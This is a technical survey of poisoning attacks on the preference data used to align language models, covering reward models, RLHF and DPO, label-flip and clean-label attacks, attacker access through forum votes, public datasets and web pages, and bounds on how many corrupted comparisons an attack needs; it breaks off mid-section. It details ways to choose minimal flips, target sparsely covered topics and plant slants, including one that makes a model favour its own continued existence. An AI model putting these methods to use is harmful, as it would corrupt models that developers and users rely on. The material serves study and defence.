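# Poisoning alignment training through the corpora used to construct preference examples

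## What preference examples are and what poisoning means

A language model trained only on web text will continue whatever text it receives. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further, partly on preference examples. A preference example is a prompt with two answers, a better one (the chosen answer) and a worse one (the rejected answer). Developers often assemble these examples from existing material, such as forum threads, user votes, public datasets and pages fetched by a search step. Any collection used this way is a source corpus. Data poisoning means adding or altering data so that a model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. This report concerns the possibility of indirect poisoning, in which someone who can write to a source corpus, but not to the developer's own files, tries to change what the model learns to treat as a good answer.

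### One comparison, from a forum to a trained model

The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (2023) holds 385,000 comparisons that Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues drew from the discussion site Reddit. In one, a cook wants to separate ten pounds of raspberries into individual seeds and finds tweezers too slow. One comment suggests Pectinex, an enzyme that breaks down fruit tissue, and adds a link. Another says that raspberry juice leaves a bright stain that fades within weeks. The label comes from Reddit's vote counts and time stamps, not from an annotator who compared the two comments. Early comments get more views and so more votes, so the compilers infer a preference when the later of two comments has the higher score. If the enzyme comment came later and scored higher, it is the chosen answer and the comment about stains is the rejected one.

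Many preference examples have a different origin. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers held conversations with language models and picked the more helpful answer at each turn. In a separate collection about harm, they picked the more harmful one. Whatever the origin, the training formula uses only the prompt x, the chosen answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l (w for winner, l for loser), and doesn't include who made the choice or why.

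A comparison is not yet a score, and most methods get from one to the other with the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score and that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends on the difference:

P(A beats B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, e is the constant 2.718…, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the zero level is therefore arbitrary for each prompt.

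A reward model is a model trained on preference examples to supply these scores. Developers often take a language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual training loss:

L(φ) = −average of log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l))

The symbol φ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, log is the natural logarithm, and the average runs over all preference examples. If the reward model scores the enzyme comment 3 points higher than the other comment, the loss for the raspberry pair is only 0.05. If it scores the enzyme comment 3 points lower, the loss is 3.05. Training lowers the average loss by widening score gaps that favour the preferred comment and reversing those that don't. This is logistic regression on score differences.

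In the raspberry pair, the enzyme comment answers the question, but it also names a product and carries a link. A label records which answer won but not why, a limitation central to *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026). The reward model learns whatever separates winners from losers across the whole dataset. If the helpful answers in thousands of pairs also praise one brand, the model can learn to reward that praise as well as helpfulness. An attacker who cannot change the labels has to exploit such correlations.

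### From scores to behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people, or a model of their judgement, prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic recipe in three steps: train a language model that can follow questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then let the language model write answers and adjust it towards those that score well. The last step maximises

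average of r_φ(x, y) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the language model, with parameters θ, gives answer y to prompt x. The reference model π_ref is the same language model before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two have drifted apart: it is the average of log(π_θ / π_ref) over the answers that the model under training writes. The positive number β sets the price of drifting. Without that price, the language model could wander off to strange answers on which the reward model's scores mean little.

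The best possible solution to this problem has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to 1, and it cancels when we compare two answers. If one answer's score rises by β, it becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to the other. If its score rises by 3β, it becomes about 20 times as likely. Real training doesn't fully reach this ideal, but the formula shows why a small undeserved bonus in the reward model can have a large effect on the finished assistant, especially when β is small.

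Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around, so that the score of an answer becomes β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss that applies to the language model directly:

L(θ) = −average of log σ( β · log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

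Each update makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so. The update is larger when the model's implied scores rank the rejected answer above the chosen one. An attacker's bad pair acts directly on the assistant, whereas in RLHF it would first train a reward model that a developer could inspect.

Preference training is only one part of how developers now finish a model. Lambert places it between fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right, supplies the score. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that GRPO, a popular algorithm for this kind of training, is robust to preference poisoning by construction because it uses no outside preference labels. But the protection comes from the automatic check rather than the algorithm. In *The Alignment Illusion*,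 Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) use GRPO to train image generators against a learned reward model, which brings preference labels back into the training. No rule can check whether an answer is kind or politically fair, so those judgements still tend to rest on somebody's preferences.

### Flips, clean labels and backdoors

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. It distinguishes this from model poisoning, in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters. Someone who writes into a source corpus can do only data poisoning. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the attacks by whether they change the label, the input, or both, as when the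 whole example is invented.

In preference data, a label flip swaps the chosen and rejected answers. The text stays the same, so a search for suspicious wording finds nothing, but the pair now trains the model to prefer the answer that was originally rejected. A reviewer who rereads both answers may well notice the swap. Clean-label poisoning avoids that risk because the label is one a human would also give. The chosen answer really is better, but it also contains something the attacker wants the model to learn.

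A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a chosen feature, the trigger, is in the prompt. Early triggers were odd strings of letters. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* and found that attackers had moved on to concepts, such as a style of writing or a sentence structure. This matters for poisoning through a source corpus because a secret string works only if somebody later types it, whereas a topic, such as a certain politician, comes up without the attacker's help. Attacks can also use no trigger and aim to change the model's behaviour for everyone, but ordinary tests detect these more easily.

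Two numbers recur in this literature. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has added or altered:

poisoning rate = poisoned training examples / all training examples

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the intended behaviour appears. Fendley and colleagues write it as an average:

attack success rate = (1/n) · Σ F(y_i, M(x_i))

There are n test cases. For the i-th case, x_i is the prompt (with the trigger, if the attack has one), M(x_i) is the poisoned model's output, and y_i is the correct output. F scores each case from 0 for failure to 1 for success, and Σ adds up the scores.

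Some researchers calculate the poisoning rate by dividing the number of poisoned examples by the number of ordinary ones, so 100 poisoned examples beside 1,000 ordinary ones make 10%, although they are 9.1% of the total. Others count tokens (the word fragments that models process) instead of examples. An attack's success rate means little without the same figure for an unpoisoned model, because guessing alone gives 50% on a question with two options.

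### What the attacker can touch

A preference example has three parts that an attacker might control, and attackers differ mainly in how many they control. In the bottom row of the table, retrieval means fetching the passages that best match a query so that a model can read them. An AI judge is a language model that decides, in place of a person, which of two answers is better.

| Attacker's access | Prompt | Candidate answers | Label |
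|---|---|---|---|
| Finished dataset | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Votes only | In a chat product, yes; on a forum, no | No | Partly |
| Candidate answers only | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Documents only | No | Only if a model draws on the document | Only if an AI judge reads the document |

The candidate answers are the ones that a person or a model compares to make the example. An attacker with access to the finished dataset can insert whole pairs, which Duan and colleagues call the label-controlled scenario. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) considers a weaker attacker, who can flip labels in a fixed dataset but cannot add a comparison. Either attacker needs a position close to the developer, as an employee, a contractor, or the publisher of a dataset that the developer downloads.

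Votes are far easier to obtain. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) considers an ordinary chatbot user who chooses the prompt and gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, while the model writes every answer. The user must therefore get the model to produce the wanted text before rewarding it. A Reddit voter has even less control, because other people wrote both the question and the comments.

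An attacker who supplies only candidate answers has the reverse problem, since they control the text but not which answer is preferred. Duan and colleagues model this attacker as a contributor to a crowdsourcing project who submits pairs of images for others to label. They also assume the contributor knows the reward model's design and has full access to the open-source model it is built on. That knowledge can make an attacker with little access to the training pipeline stronger than the word "contributor" suggests, so it helps to consider access and knowledge separately when reading any result.

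The last kind of attacker can only publish documents that a later step may read. This is the weakest access, because the attacker doesn't control the prompt, the answers or the label, and may never learn whether the document had any effect. It is also the easiest to get, because anyone can put up a web page or comment on an article without knowing which company will read it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attacker for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and calls the influence "indirect and probabilistic". The paper estimates how likely the text is to reach the training data by multiplying the chances that a page accepts it, that a crawler captures it, and that the developer's filters let it through.

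A poisoned document affects preference examples only if retrieval returns it, it changes an answer or an AI judge's verdict, and the resulting pair survives filtering. If each step succeeded half the time, one document in eight would affect the preference data, and enough of these changes would then have to accumulate to alter the trained model. However, an attacker can easily make more attempts.

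Standard terminology does not cover this case well. Vassilev and colleagues list control over documents and web pages as "resource control", a means of misleading a model while it runs, and treat control over training data as a separate capability. But when a developer trains on what a model wrote or judged after reading a web page, whoever controls that page also has limited control over the training data. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes the same overlap for AI agents, where an attacker with no access to the training pipeline poisons the environment in which the developer records the agent's actions for later training. Those recordings are not preference examples, but the attacker has the same kind of access.

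### What the attacker wants

The narrowest goal of poisoning is to teach the model a false fact. Hillel and colleagues use an invented animal and fake financial news, and they test for success by asking the model about them in multiple-choice and open questions. A second language model grades the open answers.

A slant towards one person or product is broader and need not involve any false sentences. Graf and colleagues measure it with pairs of completions that are identical except that two names, such as Boeing and Airbus, are swapped, and check which version the model rates as more probable. They use pairs that were absent from the training data to separate a general slant from memory of particular sentences. Hahm and colleagues count how often answers contain the brand name, which they call the bias rate. They also give a reward model two answers of similar content, one with the planted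 feature and one without it, to see which it scores higher.

The attacker's broadest goal is to change what the model treats as good, across subjects the attacker never wrote about. Hahm and colleagues consider cases such as claims that one gender is superior, praise of military discipline as a supreme virtue, and answers that favour the model's own continued existence. A word search cannot find these reliably, so another language model has to grade the answers. *SAFER* (2025) offers a test for the reward model, which should become worse at judging safety while its scores on ordinary chat hold steady. The steady chat scores distinguish this targeted change from a general decline in the reward model.

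The slant and the broad change count as shaping a model's values, because they alter which answers it favours and carry over to new questions. A false fact alters what the model asserts about one thing, but the distinction is not sharp, since enough false claims about one company's safety record would amount to a slant against it. The best evidence that poisoning has shaped a model's values is its behaviour on questions far from the planted material. A shift in a reward model's scores is weaker evidence than the same shift in the trained assistant's answers, because it still has to pass through reinforcement learning before it reaches users.

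## Which outside sources feed preference data in published pipelines

Developers' own papers show that outsiders supply five kinds of material to preference training: prompts, candidate answers, the web pages that models consult when judging an answer, the labelled examples that guide AI judges, and votes. A stranger's text or vote can therefore reach the training process. The papers don't show that an attack would work, because none of the developers tried to poison their own pipeline.

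Some pipelines use this material to build preference pairs, which a developer can store and inspect, and which other developers may later reuse. Others score each answer directly, so a reviewer has no pairs to inspect and has to examine the scorer and its sources instead.

### Votes on forums and in chat products

In the Stanford dataset, Reddit users supply the prompts, the answers and the votes. A comment starts with a score of 1 and needs a score of 2 to qualify, so one net upvote is enough. The dataset then treats a later comment with 3 points as better than an earlier one with 2. The compilers took up to 50 comments from each post and compared them with each other, so one popular late comment could be the chosen answer in as many as 49 pairs. Scores are public, and the compilers warn that a high score attracts further upvotes. They removed the addresses behind hyperlinks but kept any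 that users had typed out, so links typed in comments can end up in the training data.

Other rules make manipulation harder. A post needs a score of at least 10, and the compilers started from the 1,000 top-scoring posts in each of 18 forums, then searched for similar ones. They left out comments by moderators and by the person who asked the question. Every post dates from before 2023, so new votes can't change the published files, although researchers have poisoned copies of them in experiments. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still uses the data, turning it into chosen and rejected answers for preference alignment.

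Some developers have built larger datasets from forum votes. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), the AI company Anthropic prepared 5.8 million training pairs from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, 1.1 million from Reddit upvotes and 1.4 million from Wikipedia edits. Alibaba's Qwen team later built about 15 million pairs from StackExchange alone for *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), sampling two answers to the same question and treating the one with more net votes as better. The team had first trained reward models on 800,000 pairs each from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora, and StackExchange gave the best results.

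The Qwen team used the model trained on these forum votes as the starting point for a reward model, continued its training on the company's own preference data, and then used it in reinforcement learning for QwQ-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. The finished model scored 78.1 on an internal creative-writing benchmark, compared with 73.5 when the team left out the forum stage. Some of what the reward model learned from the votes therefore survived two later stages of training. But this was a general gain in quality from millions of votes, and a planted preference for one brand might not last as well.

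*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on reactions from users of its chatbot, Meta AI, who can press on an answer and leave a heart. The model learned from 1 million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart, and it scores each answer on its own, without pairs. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart, so the team raised the share in the training data to 10%, or about 100,000 examples. A group that got 1,000 coordinated hearts into that sample would account for 1% of the hearts in it. Users also supplied many of the prompts for the later reinforcement learning, but this gives them some influence only over the topics, not over which answers are preferred.

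Han and colleagues call user feedback "occasionally adversarial" but did little to filter it. They noticed that users rarely reward a refusal, even a proper one, and tried to remove the resulting examples with a safety classifier. When that barely helped, they kept the data, including the adversarial examples, and relied on a separate safety reward they had trained on experts' labels. That reward penalises harmful answers but offers no obvious protection against a harmless-looking slant, such as praise for a product.

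The team then trained assistants with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with none. The assistant's tone became more bubbly, and too much optimisation led to repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Some users' reactions had changed the answers that others received. However, those users weren't coordinating, and many of them rewarded cheerfulness, whereas an attacker would have to push for something that most users don't reward.

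Visitors to Arena, a public site for comparing models, write the prompts and cast the votes. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents 6,858 comparisons in which users asked two hidden models to build a website and picked the better result. Its filters drop ties and require between one and ten minutes of interaction with the websites. This removes careless votes but wouldn't stop an attacker who spends the required time.

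### Public datasets and the examples that guide AI judges

Developers can also download preference pairs that others have made. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a collection of 40 million pairs from more than 40 sources on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a dataset. In over 99% of the collection, language models wrote the prompt, the answers or both. The publisher of such a dataset has full control over its pairs, but the Skywork AI team chose which sources to include. The team removed duplicates, empty answers and overlaps with benchmarks, which are accidental flaws rather than attacks. Audits have also found many unintentional errors in public preference data.

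The team first had people check a core of the data. Language models wrote notes on each pair, describing the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want, and how to judge that pair. Fewer than 20 annotators then reviewed some of the pairs alongside these notes, and corrected the notes as well. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. The pairs they verified form the gold set. Liu and colleagues put its size at fewer than 500,000 pairs, but their stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months would produce only about 80,000 to 120,000.

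The gold set then guided the labelling of other pairs over eight rounds. In each round the team trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the gold set. For a given gold pair, p is the probability that the reward model assigns to the correct choice. The software used p to decide how many similar pairs, k, to fetch from the unverified pool:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 · (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

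A gold pair that the reward model gets wrong brings in eight new pairs. One that it gets right with p = 0.7 brings in three, and one with p = 0.95 brings in one. This adds more data where the reward model is weaker.

For each new pair, the software next searched the gold set for up to eight similar examples and gave them, with their human labels, to a group of AI judges. Each judge compared the two answers several times, with their order randomized, and the software combined the verdicts. In the final phase some judges could search the web, so outside pages could also affect a label. The eight rounds covered just under a million pairs.

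This arrangement can make one gold example more influential than an ordinary training pair, because it may guide the verdicts on many others. The software measures similarity by the prompt and the notes, not the answers, so whoever wrote the example's prompt has some influence over which pairs it guides. In a test on the gold set, adding retrieved examples raised the judges' agreement with the human labels from 87% to 93% on objective questions and from 77% to 84% on subjective ones. A person must approve an outsider's pair before it can serve as a gold example, which should stop crude attempts. A clean-label pair is designed to pass such inspection, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether one could bias the judges' verdicts on other pairs.

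The pipeline processed the remaining 39 million or so pairs without human checks. If the best reward model from the first stage gave the published label a probability above 50%, the pipeline kept the pair as it was. Otherwise the AI judges decided, again using gold examples. Another filter kept a pair if a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs agreed with the published label and either the judges or the first reward model did too. About 26 million pairs remained. People who later examined a sample agreed with 86% of the decisions to keep a label and 92% of the decisions to reverse one.

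| Step | What an outsider may have written | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting public pairs | Prompt, both answers and label | The team chooses the sources |
| Building the gold set | Prompt and both answers | Annotators verify the label and the notes |
| Labelling with AI judges | The pair, the text of the gold examples and any web pages the judges read | Only of the gold examples |
| Extending to the remaining pairs | Prompt, both answers and label | None, apart from a later sample |

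The automatic filters test whether a label is right, so they should catch many label flips but are poorly suited to catching clean-label pairs. Liu and colleagues trained an experimental model on discarded pairs with the labels reversed. Whatever the reward models learn can reach an assistant. When the team used its strongest standard reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B, the assistant's average score on four chat benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 40.9.

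### Web pages that shape answers and verdicts

A web search step lets people who write web pages influence preference data, even if they have never published a dataset or voted on answers. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RACE-Align*, built 5,000 preference pairs about traditional Chinese medicine. For each question, the rejected answer came from the language model Qwen3-235B-A22B, which answered without a search. For the chosen answer, a web search tool collected material on the question, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used it to write a chain of reasoning and a final answer.

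The answer that draws on the web is preferred by design, without any comparison of quality. A planted page would therefore have to appear in the search results and influence the writing model, but it wouldn't have to persuade a judge. The instructions also required Gemini to use the retrieved material implicitly, so the finished pair may not show where a claim came from.

Yan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 4,900 of these pairs with DPO. Five volunteers with a background in traditional Chinese medicine rated its answers 4.5 out of 5 for reasoning in the style of that tradition, compared with 1.5 for the original model, but its score for factual accuracy fell from 4.2 to 3.8. The researchers acknowledge that the quality of retrieved material needs careful attention. Their results don't link the loss of accuracy to bad pages, but they show that training on answers preferred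 by design doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate.

Web pages can also determine an answer's score. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, reward a model for avoiding statements that conflict with retrieved evidence. Their prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with OpenAI's models. Before training, they searched Google for each prompt and saved up to ten pages. During training, the software retrieves the eight most relevant passages for each answer, and another language model looks for contradictions:

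r(x, y) = 0 if answer y contradicts the retrieved passages, and 1 otherwise

This binary retrieval-augmented reward builds no preference pairs. It reduced the rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3%.

A false page would act as a veto in this system. It can't earn a planted claim any extra reward, but it can bring the score of an answer with a true statement down to 0. The effect on training depends on the other answers to the same prompt, because the algorithm, GRPO, turns each score r_i into a relative one:

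A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers, and four contain a true statement that the false page contradicts. If those four score 0 and the others score 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. After normalization, the answers with the true statement get −1 and the others get +1, so the model learns to leave the statement out. If all eight contain it, they all score 0 and the model has no better answer to learn from. An answer that repeats the page's false claim would score 1 only if none of the other passages contradicted it. It would therefore be easier for the attacker to make the model omit a true statement than to make it repeat a false one.

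The same evidence can also produce preference pairs. For a comparison with DPO, Chen and colleagues had the model write eight answers to each prompt and checked their claims against the saved pages. They then paired the two answers with the largest gap in measured accuracy, provided that their lengths differed by less than 10%. A false page could cause the more truthful answer to be labeled as the rejected one. Both versions come from university and non-profit researchers, but Wang and colleagues report that developers increasingly use retrieval to check facts when they reward models.

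### Preference examples that a model reads while answering

A developer can also use preference data without training on it. *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Halloran, 2026) introduces RAG-Pref, which keeps chosen and rejected answers in separate searchable stores. When a user asks a question, the software turns it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the closest answers in each store. It then instructs the model to follow the chosen examples and avoid the rejected ones. Halloran designed the method to help AI agents refuse harmful requests, but also tested it on general chat with five models. RAG-Pref beat other training-free methods by an average of 9.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.1% on MT-Bench.

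RAG-Pref builds no pairs and gives no scores, but it exposes the model to whatever is in the two stores. If a developer filled them from public datasets, an outsider could word an example to target a topic, because the search matches the user's question to the text of stored answers. The rejected answers matter too, since Halloran proves that they carry information beyond what the chosen ones provide if the model makes use of examples in its prompt. A planted example could affect an answer as soon as the search returned it, and its effect wouldn't have to persist through training. It would also be easier to remove, because the model's parameters never change and deleting the example would end its influence on later answers.

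## Mathematical results on how many corrupted comparisons matter

Suppose a preference dataset holds 100,000 pairs, and ten of them compare two kinds of answer, A and B, on one narrow topic. A wins seven times and B three times. If only pairs on that topic affect its scores, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives A a 70% chance of winning, or a score lead of log(7/3) ≈ 0.85. An attacker then adds five pairs in which B wins. The count becomes 7 to 8, A's lead becomes log(7/8) ≈ −0.13, and the reward model scores B higher.

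The five planted pairs are 0.005% of the dataset but a third of the pairs on the topic. Reversing a lead of four wins takes five added pairs, however large the rest of the dataset is. Flipping labels requires fewer changes because each flip moves a win from A to B, so three flips turn 7 to 3 into 4 to 6.

In the ideal case, training with β = 0.1 would multiply the reference model's odds of A over B by about 4,800 under the original scores and by about 0.26 after the attack.

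The example assumes that the topic has its own score gap, but a real reward model uses the same parameters for many topics. Suppose 90 comparisons on related topics also favour A, by 63 to 27, and the model fits one gap to all of them. The five planted pairs then change the total from 70–30 to 70–35, and A keeps a lead of log 2 ≈ 0.69. Generalisation protects the topic here, but it can also spread an attack, since enough planted pairs on one topic would shift the scores on related ones. An attacker would therefore do best to target something that few honest comparisons touch, such as the name of a new product. Most experiments report the poisoned share of the whole dataset, which doesn't show how many honest comparisons bear on the target. Researchers still dispute whether that share or the absolute number of poisoned examples is the better guide to an attack's effect.

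### How one flipped label changes DPO

To calculate the effect of a flip exactly, theorists simplify the language model. They describe each prompt and answer by a fixed list of numbers, the features ψ(x, y), and train only a list of weights θ:

π_θ(y | x) = e^(θ · ψ(x, y)) / (the sum of e^(θ · ψ(x, y′)) over all answers y′)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A policy of this form is called log-linear. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) point out in *Provably Robust DPO* that, in a language model, it corresponds to freezing everything except the last layer.

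Let v = ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l) be the difference in features between the chosen and the rejected answer. DPO uses only ratios of probabilities for the same prompt, so the sums cancel, and the loss for one pair becomes

ℓ(θ) = −log σ(z), with z = β (θ − θ_ref) · v

where θ_ref holds the weights of the reference model. The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and z changes with θ at the rate βv. The gradient is therefore

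g = −β σ(−z) v

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so this pair moves them in the direction v, towards the chosen answer. Flipping the label swaps the two answers, which turns v into −v and z into −z:

g_flipped = β σ(z) v

g_flipped − g = β (σ(z) + σ(−z)) v = βv

The last step holds because σ(z) and σ(−z) always add up to 1. With β = 0.1 and a model that scores both answers equally (z = 0), the flip changes the gradient from −0.05v to 0.05v. If the model scores the chosen answer much higher (z = 3), the gradient goes from about −0.005v to about 0.095v. The shift is 0.1v in both cases and does not depend on the weights θ, so anyone who knows the features can work out the effect of every possible flip before training begins.

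In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai use this to choose which labels to flip. Their attacker wants training to end at particular weights θ†. Training ends where the total gradient is zero, so the attacker calculates the gradient g† of the clean data at θ† and looks for flips that cancel it:

sum of βv over the flipped pairs = −g†

In the 7-to-3 example, the target is a tie between A and B, and v is the features of A minus those of B. At the tie, each win for A contributes −½βv and each win for B contributes ½βv, for a total of −2βv. Flipping two of A's wins brings the total to zero, which agrees with the simple count of 5 to 5.

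With hundreds of features, the flips must cancel g† in every direction at once. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The three researchers offer two approximate methods. One treats the task as a search for a nearby point in a grid and adds a penalty for each flip. The other is a greedy method that picks the pair whose shift points most nearly along what remains of the target, subtracts that shift, and repeats until it runs out of flips. They prove conditions under which each method finds the right set, if one exists.

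They also prove limits on any attacker. Features have a length of at most 1, so one flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β, and an exact attack needs at least |g†| / (2β) flips. A second limit takes the directions into account. No set of K flips can bring the gradient at θ† within ε of zero if

(|g†| − ε)² > B² (K + μK(K − 1))

where B is the length of the largest single shift and μ is the greatest similarity in direction between any two shifts, from 0 to 1. If B = 1 and all the shifts are perpendicular, ten flips can move the gradient by at most √10 ≈ 3.2. If they all point the same way, the limit is 10. A dataset with many near-identical comparisons therefore gives a label-flipper more to work with.

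In a test on real data, the researchers took 50 pairs from the Stanford forum dataset, picked seven at random, and calculated the target that flipping those seven would produce. Both methods recovered all seven. Retraining on the flipped data moved the policy 0.224 away from the clean one, and in related runs the policy ended about 0.012 from the target. But the test guaranteed that a solution existed, and seven flips in 50 is a poisoning rate of 14%. The distance to the target also barely changed in settings where the grid method chose many wrong labels, so it is weak evidence of precise control. In a larger test with ten flips among 401 pairs, the proof of recovery covered only one or two flips, although the greedy method often worked beyond that range. The trained model only ranked fixed answers and wrote no text.

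### How many comparisons an attacker must add

An attacker who can insert whole pairs has more freedom. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther et al., 2025) calculates how many invented comparisons are needed to make a learner adopt a target policy. It assumes that the attacker knows the existing data, the learner and the reference model, and can construct a pair with any desired difference in features, so the attack can consist of many copies of one well-chosen pair.

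A single copy has limited force. If its two answers are almost alike, it gives the weights little direction. If they are very different, the model soon ranks them correctly and the gradient fades. The best compromise is the maximum of x / (1 + e^x), about 0.278, and this constant appears in all the results. For RLHF applied to single answers, one of their bounds, rounded up, is

pairs needed ≤ (λ|ω†|² + 2n|ω†|) / 0.278

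Here ω† is a set of reward weights that makes the target policy optimal, n is the number of existing pairs, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With λ = 1, |ω†| = 1 and n = 100,000, the bound is about 720,000 pairs, or roughly seven times the size of the original dataset.

That figure is an upper bound, and a real attack may need far fewer pairs. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites the work as showing that the number of pairs an attacker needs grows linearly with the dataset, but only the upper bounds grow this way. For RLHF without a reference model, Nika and colleagues also give the size of a working attack in terms of the gradient of the existing data at the target weights. If the existing data already leads to the target, the attack needs zero pairs. If a topic has its own features and only ten comparisons, the other 99,990 pairs do little to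 prevent a change on that topic.

For DPO, the researchers prove a lower bound as well. Leaving out the rounding, it is

pairs needed ≥ (λ / 0.278) · (|θ† − θ_ref| − √ε′)² − n

where ε′ is the tolerated squared error in the weights. With no existing data, an upper bound of the same form matches it. The number of pairs then grows with the square of the distance between the target and the reference model, so a small slant is much cheaper than a complete change of behaviour.

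Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference model. This comparison is weak for large datasets because the lower bound subtracts n, the number of existing pairs. With λ = 1 and 100,000 existing pairs, the bound stays below zero until the target is more than about 167 units from the reference model, on a scale where no feature vector is longer than 1. The researchers acknowledge that the bound is uninformative in such cases but expect targets to be far enough away in practice, which may well not be true of a subtle preference for one brand.

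### Finding a cheaper set of flips

An annotator who is paid to label pairs can't invent new ones, but may be able to get the same result with fewer false labels. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, start from a reward model with fixed features. Let p_i be the share of annotators who prefer the first answer in pair i, and let v_i be that answer's features minus the other's. At the best fit, the gradient is zero:

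sum of σ(r · v_i) v_i = sum of p_i v_i

The labels affect the reward model only through the sum on the right, which has one entry per feature. If there are more pairs than features, many sets of labels give exactly the same reward model, and the attacker can pick the set that differs least from the honest one. If two pairs have opposite differences, v and −v, an attack that reverses both labels wastes two flips because their effects cancel.

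If labels may take fractional values, finding the smallest set of corrupted labels is a convex optimization problem that standard software can solve. The software then rounds the result to valid labels, which can weaken the attack. In simulations, this optimization reduced the number of corrupted labels needed once there were about five times as many pairs as features. The analysis also implies that, if the features stay fixed, a given attack needs more corrupted labels when they are richer, because the attacker has more sums to match.

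Kusaka and colleagues tested the method on an existing attack that flips 5% of labels so that a model writes longer answers. They used DPO to train three models on two public datasets, which contain 73,907 and 160,800 pairs. The models have between 3,072 and 5,120 features. The last two columns of the table give the increase in answer length compared with training on clean labels.

| Dataset and model | Flips saved | Original attack | Cheaper attack |
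|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

The larger dataset allowed larger reductions in flipped labels, as the theory predicts, but the attack also lost some of its effect there, including half of it with Phi-3.5-mini. Even the best reduction leaves about 5,600 flipped labels in HH-RLHF, which is still a large attack. On a third dataset, with only 3,820 pairs, the method gave no reduction. These experiments trained whole language models rather than just a last layer, which suggests that calculations with fixed features can still be useful when the features change during training.

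### Training that tolerates corrupted comparisons

Other theorists have changed the training method so that wrong labels do less damage. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan assume that each label has the same chance ε of being flipped, independently of the rest. If L is the usual DPO loss for a pair as labelled and L′ is the loss with the label reversed, they train on

L_robust = [(1 − ε) L − ε L′] / (1 − 2ε)

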